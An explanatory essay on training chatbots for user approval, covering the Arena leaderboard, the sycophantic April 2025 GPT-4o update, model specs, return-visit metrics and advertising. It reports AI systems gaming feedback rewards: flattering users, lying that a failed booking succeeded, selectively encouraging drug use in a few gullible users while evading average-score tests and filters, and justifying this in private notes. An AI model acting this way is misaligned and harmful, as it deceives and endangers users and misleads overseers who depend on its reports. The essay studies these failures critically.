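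Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so no person had voted for the trained model. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard has a correlation of 98.6% with the Arena. But a correlation across models that weren't trained on such data may not hold for one that was. Meena's perplexity had the same problem. The experiment is better evidence that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving much in general.

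The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they listed only 47 as retired. A model that no longer appears keeps a score based on old requests and opponents, which makes it harder to compare with newer models.

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena didn't accept a limit that strict, but it promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but a company can still choose the version whose style pleases voters most.

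### The Arena in 2026

The student project is now a business, which changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, writes in *$100M in eight months* that the site has collected more than 82 million votes and draws over 10 million visitors a month, and that annualized revenue passed $100 million in June. Constantin (2026) explains in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the money comes from selling AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's visitors. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

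Arena earns money from companies that it ranks. This doesn't mean they can buy a higher rank, but the service helps them learn what voters like, which they can use to make their models more useful or merely more appealing. Angelopoulos tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values", and this is more accurate now that companies pay to study the votes.

Arena now also measures things other than preference. Its Agent Mode, launched in spring 2026, gives models long tasks, and the company checks whether they finish them and how often they make things up. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena has also added an Alignment Index, which measures how AI departs from human values in real use.

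### Thumbs as a reward

Votes on the Arena mostly affect which version a company releases. OpenAI went further and used the public's judgements to train ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing another update, which reached all users by the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users.

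The new version of GPT‑4o praised people excessively, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

As with InstructGPT, OpenAI first trains ChatGPT's models on good answers, written by people or by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The reward now combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

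The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. With made-up numbers, a frank reply earns 2 from the primary reward and −1 from thumbs, while a flattering reply earns 1 and 2. If w, the weight on thumbs, is 0, the frank reply wins by 2 to 1. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 2 to 1.5, because the thumbs reward outweighs the frank reply's lead on the primary reward. OpenAI describes something like this when it says the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Neither account gives the actual formula or weights.

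A thumbs-down is useful feedback because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong. Chai's low star ratings were also more informative than its high ones. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because people give it both to replies that helped them and to replies that merely agreed with them.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and listed other possible causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases, memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI reports no comparison with the same update trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so that feedback is a likely but unproven cause. GPT-4o had also been trained with paid ratings and imitation, both of which can produce sycophancy.

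### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs, choices between two replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
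| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style |

The A/B test was the weakest safeguard, even though it involved real users, because it partly judged the model by the approval OpenAI had trained it to earn. A good result was almost to be expected, as it was when crowd workers rated LaMDA.

The offline tests could have caught the problem. Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include such a test. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than harm to users from excessive praise for bad ideas.

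Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision the company has since called wrong. At the time, it probably looked like respect for users, since a few employees disliked the new tone and the public didn't seem to mind it. But the experts were better placed than users judging individual replies to notice that the model agreed with nearly everything.

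By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also announce even small changes, since it had released the April update with little explanation. Most importantly, it promised to treat behavioral problems, such as sycophancy or making things up, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. That rule would have stopped the April update if managers had been willing to act on a few testers' unease.

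In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a reaction to one reply, because people have time to find out that a plan the chatbot praised was a bad idea. But users of companion apps often stay for a year without being better off. A choice of personalities helps people who dislike flattery, but not those who want it.

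### The experiment with simulated thumbs

In the year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on thumbs. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Then they repeated a cycle:

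1. The chatbot answers thousands of simulated users, whose messages and reactions come from other language models.
2. The simulated users' reactions give the best conversations a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down.
3. The researchers train the chatbot to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. They use a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas RLHF normally needs pairs.

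They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user wants support for something harmful, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| The user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
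| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| The user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues also found it in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to Llama.

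### Two users in a hundred

Many people who talk about a drug problem would be grateful for honest advice. To keep the first setting realistic, Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the simulated users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement. They gave the users who rewarded encouragement a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others sound advice. In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up for good advice and two give it for encouragement. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that always encourages gets two, and one that can tell the users apart gets all 100. Harming two people adds only two thumbs-up, but that was enough for training to produce the behavior. The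 result also held when the background didn't explicitly say that the user was gullible.

Average scores hide this almost completely. Williams and colleagues ran Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language on their trained chatbots. Even chatbots that had learned to encourage everyone often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were affected, there was no difference. An A/B test comparing average approval would be even more misleading, because it would show a slight improvement.

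Paid judges are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A chatbot usually has no information about the contractor who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what pleases judges on average. When it replies to a user, it can draw on their conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones.

### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, into every round of training. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

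They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot went from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter didn't flag this as harmful, and a user might not see it as harmful either. In the settings about drug use and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained.

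The researchers also let one chatbot write private notes before it answered. In these notes, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, although nobody had trained it to write them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but warn that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Reading the notes would have revealed little anyway, because the reasons sounded kind.

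### How far simulated users can be trusted

All the feedback in this experiment came from simulated users. The researchers set up these users to reward harmful replies, and chose the four settings because they expected problems there. They call the setup for users who are unsure about a harmful act unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, or how much flattery a company should expect if it adds thumbs ratings to its training rewards.

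OpenAI's training also differed in that thumbs were one signal among several, and the others were meant to limit their influence. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on little besides user feedback, except when they added safety data. Their result is best read as showing that the mechanism works once some users reward harmful replies. That much is convincing, because the chatbots started out well-behaved and simple training was enough to change them. The researchers say they didn't test this on real people partly because it would expose some of them to the harm. As supporting evidence, they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues that did use real people.

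GPT-4o flattered so many users that the public noticed within days. The 2024 experiment suggests that a fault affecting only a few dependent users could have lasted much longer.

### Return visits

OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the results of an A/B test without specifying which ones. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that these patterns included return visits. According to their report, OpenAI had tested several candidates for the April update, and people who used the winning version were more likely to come back each day. Employees responsible for the model's behavior found that version too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

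This fits OpenAI's own description of the decision and makes it more specific. The company had said openly in August 2025 that it tracked whether people came back, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and cared less about how much time they spent. That distinction is sensible for an assistant, but people also return because they enjoy being flattered, and Chai's retention tests had the same weakness.

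### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some describing the older model as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI made it available again to paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

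The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain this attachment. People had grown fond of the versions before and after it, which OpenAI considered more balanced. Part of their distress, like that of Replika's users, came from losing something familiar. Until GPT-4o was removed, their fondness for it would have raised its score on a measure of approval.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Some users came to serious harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed such cases after Hill reported in the New York Times on people whose conversations with ChatGPT sent them "spiraling". In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that its design fostered dependence. Seven more suits followed in California in November, four over suicides and the others over delusions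 and mental breakdowns. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It argued in court that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

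Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, so the added reward from thumbs ratings can't have contributed to his death. If ChatGPT did contribute, it was the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained with its usual rewards and restored when it withdrew the update.

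## Written goals: what companies now say they want

Besides numerical measures such as turns, votes and thumbs, many developers now publish their aims in prose, in documents usually called model specs. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic released a long constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Microsoft followed in September, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

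Written goals can include things that no app records, such as a user's long-term interests. But someone still has to turn those goals into scores before training can use them, and the company still has to earn money.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

Three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wants ChatGPT to help people get something done and then "get back to" their lives. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. This is nearly the reverse of XiaoIce's aim of more conversation turns per session (CPS).

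OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It doesn't explain how it finds out whether someone did what they came for. Return visits are easy to count, so OpenAI could end up using them to choose which version to keep, even if it cares more about whether people did what they came for.

The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", but none for users who want to stop because the conversation wasn't helpful.

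### What return visits can show

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people ask a chatbot for help sleeping. Version A solves the problem for 60 of them, and version B is more soothing but solves it for only 20. With either version, three quarters of the people whose problem was solved come back later for something else.

| | Version A (60 solved) | Version B (20 solved) |
| --- | --- | --- |
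| Returning users, if everyone with an unsolved problem comes back | 85 | 95 |
| Returning users, if a quarter of them come back | 55 | 35 |

Return visits point to the better version only if enough disappointed people leave. That is a reasonable assumption for code, because users soon find out if a program doesn't run. It is much less safe for comfort or personal advice, where people may not realize they got nothing useful.

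Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 2025 in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how many people would have returned. Still, the results are direct evidence that flattery can raise the measure OpenAI watches while making the advice worse.

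The time between visits also matters. Someone who returns once a month probably has a new task, while someone who returns daily could be a busy programmer or a person who can't stop. A company could tell these cases apart by asking a sample of returning users whether their earlier problem was solved.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for the company (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user with little money is thinking of upgrading from the free plan, mostly for quick coding hints and help with emails. In the approved reply, the model says that the free plan may be enough.

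The October 2026 version groups the rules under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic's constitution relies on judgment even more and gives reasons at length. On the subjects that matter here, the two companies want similar things:

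| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | The model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI (2025 version) | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, because it adds something to people's lives |
| Flattery | The model should be objective by default and not guess at what people want to hear | Claude should give honest opinions and avoid sycophancy |
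| Reliance | No relationship that undermines the "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (2025 version) | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
| Long-term interests | The model may point out what a user could later regret, but the user decides | Claude should weigh the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic |

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. In the 2025 version, the rules on revenue and human relationships are at the highest level, which neither users nor outside developers can override. A companion app built on OpenAI's models therefore couldn't legitimately instruct them to tell users "I exist solely for you", as the chatbot in the farewell experiments did. The rules on objectivity and truthfulness are at a lower level, which developers can override with explicit instructions.

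OpenAI's examples are more revealing than its general rules. If a user says they feel lonely tonight, the model must not reply that it wishes it could hold them and that talking to them makes it happy. The approved reply offers to talk about the loneliness or something else, and asks what would help most. This avoids false intimacy, but it also invites another message and doesn't mention calling a friend. OpenAI also tells the model never to change the subject or quit the conversation when a user is discussing mental health. That rules out the random changes of subject Facebook relied on to make BlenderBot safer.

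### Approval now or regret later

The hardest question in both documents is what to do when a user's wishes conflict with their interests. In the new passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where it is most needed, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore raise what the user may have overlooked, for example that they might regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made.

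That answer is sensible for an email, where the warning takes one sentence and the user can ignore it. It is harder to apply to someone who talks to a chatbot every night, enjoys it, and has stopped seeing friends. One warning may do nothing, and a warning every night would be unbearable. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases.

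Mowshowitz reads OpenAI as setting rules of action and Anthropic as emphasizing character. He thinks OpenAI's latest revision widened this gap by removing or reducing guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. OpenAI counted much of this as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. DeepMind's work on Sparrow showed that rules are easier to test, but a kind character might prevent faults that no rule anticipated.

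According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. It may take a particular perspective when someone explicitly asks, but shouldn't do so based on a guess about what they would like to hear. This assumes builders can separate style from substance, which was difficult even for Chatbot Arena, since a warm tone is often part of flattery. OpenAI also wants the model to use memories and past conversations to understand what people intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can increase inappropriate agreement, so models will need training to use what they know about someone without agreeing with them more.

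### How the words reach the model

A language model doesn't follow a document just because its owner has published one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people, and as usually running up to three months ahead of how the models behave. It names deliberative alignment as one of the training techniques that help. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2024, for safety rules such as when to refuse a dangerous request:

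1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules. It writes out how the rules apply, then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall and apply them by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the rules, and these scores become the reward.

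Anthropic uses Claude for much of this work. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution would matter, drafts replies that fit it, and ranks possible replies. This extends the 2022 method, in which an AI judge compared replies using a short list of principles.

In both cases, training still optimizes a number. An AI judge scores how well a reply fits the text, and that score is a proxy for what the text's writers meant. A judge may accept a reply that flatters the user for ten lines and mentions friends and family in the last. The score is also only one part of the reward, so users' approval can outweigh it, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had already written in its February 2025 Model Spec, two months before that update, that models should not be sycophantic.

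OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec, it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The company says it treats accidentally taught behavior as a serious bug.

The rule against pursuing revenue covers what the model does in a conversation, but it doesn't by itself stop managers from choosing the version that brings in the most money. The model's replies could then favor revenue even if the model has no such goal. OpenAI addressed part of this gap in the 2026 post, where it says it intends to optimize replies "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". That is a stronger promise, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the rewards and the results of A/B tests. OpenAI also gets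 to decide what time counts as "non-beneficial".

### Do the models comply?

The companies' own tests show considerable progress:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August 2025: prompts designed to provoke flattery | Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: difficult conversations about emotional reliance | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% after an update to GPT-5 |
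| Anthropic, December 2025: taking over conversations in which an older model had behaved badly, for example by flattering the user | Claude Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37% |

OpenAI had promised more tests of emotional impact in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a 2025 post by Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that the October update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80% in OpenAI's internal tests and clinicians' reviews. OpenAI wrote the definition, trained the model to meet it and ran the tests, so a large improvement was likely. The improvement is probably real, but the figures measure changes in the model's replies and don't show whether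 users became less dependent.

Anthropic's test is harder because the model has to depart from what it has already told the user. The same models had done much better than their predecessors on Anthropic's usual sycophancy tests, which start new conversations. Anthropic said that Haiku's objections could feel excessive to users and that it had toned them down in Opus, which probably lowered Opus's score. Users who have come to depend on a chatbot are likely to be far into a conversation like those in this test, so the low scores here matter more than a good average over new conversations.

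In March 2026, OpenAI also released a set of tests meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that successive models broadly improved, but concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples per statement can show which rules a model tends to break, but could easily miss a fault that affects two users in a hundred.

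### Subscriptions, usage and advertising

OpenAI's case that its incentives are sound is simple. If ChatGPT really helps people, they will subscribe and stay subscribed, so in its words "Our goals are aligned with yours". The cost of computing adds some support. In a simple model,

monthly profit from a subscriber = fee − c × messages

monthly profit from a free user who sees ads = (a − c) × messages

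Here c is the cost of answering a message and a is the average advertising revenue per message. If, for example, c is 1 cent and a is 3 cents, 300 extra messages from a subscriber cost the company $3, while 300 from a user who sees ads earn it a net $6. Advertising therefore gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, while a fixed fee gives it a reason to keep them short, which is one reason why paid plans have usage limits.

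But the first formula leaves out renewals. People are more likely to keep paying for something they use every day, whether it helps them or they have just become attached to it. Replika and other companion apps also sell subscriptions.

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that daily and weekly user numbers keep setting records, and that annualized revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Friar expects use to become deeper and more persistent as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", and says that this predictability strengthens the business. This doesn't contradict the August 2025 statement, since people can form useful habits. But Friar presents active users and revenue as evidence of success, and gives no figure for how many people did what they came to do.

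OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. It promised that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it wouldn't optimize for time spent. Friar argues that relevant options are valuable to people close to a decision, provided the ads are clearly labeled and useful. Friar also wants the company's ways of making money to "feel native to the experience", which could conflict with clear labeling, because an ad that blends in is easier to mistake for advice. The Model Spec wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it covers the model and not the whole product, so an objective answer could still appear above a persuasive ad.

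Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from the replies would create an incentive to get people to stay longer and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The position was commercial as well as principled, since Anthropic was advertising it against OpenAI at the time. Anthropic also earns money from heavy use, because it charges business customers by the amount of text its models process and write. A wordy answer therefore brings in more than a concise one, though customers who notice can switch to a competitor.

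Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the ad tests began, made the critics' case in the New York Times. She worried that advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules later, as she thought had happened at Facebook. She didn't consider ads wrong in themselves and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. There was no evidence at that point that ads had changed ChatGPT's answers. But a team that compares versions by revenue can gradually select for longer use without anyone deciding to break a promise.

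### Following users after the conversation

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, not only whether they like a reply when they read it. More than 90 physicians also helped it write criteria for judging long conversations. These criteria can improve replies, but they apply only to the transcript, not to what happened to the user afterward.

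In a randomized trial that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025, 2,302 British adults had 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Some asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, and a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who got advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and people may exaggerate how closely they followed the advice. Still, a company that measured only whether people took the advice would have counted the trial as a success.

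Anthropic has looked for signs of user regret in its own records. In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported using an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's value judgments or sent a message Claude had written, often with signs of regret.

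These users had come back to the same conversation to report what happened, so the records leave out everyone who regretted the advice and left, or who never found out it was wrong. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving Claude high ratings.
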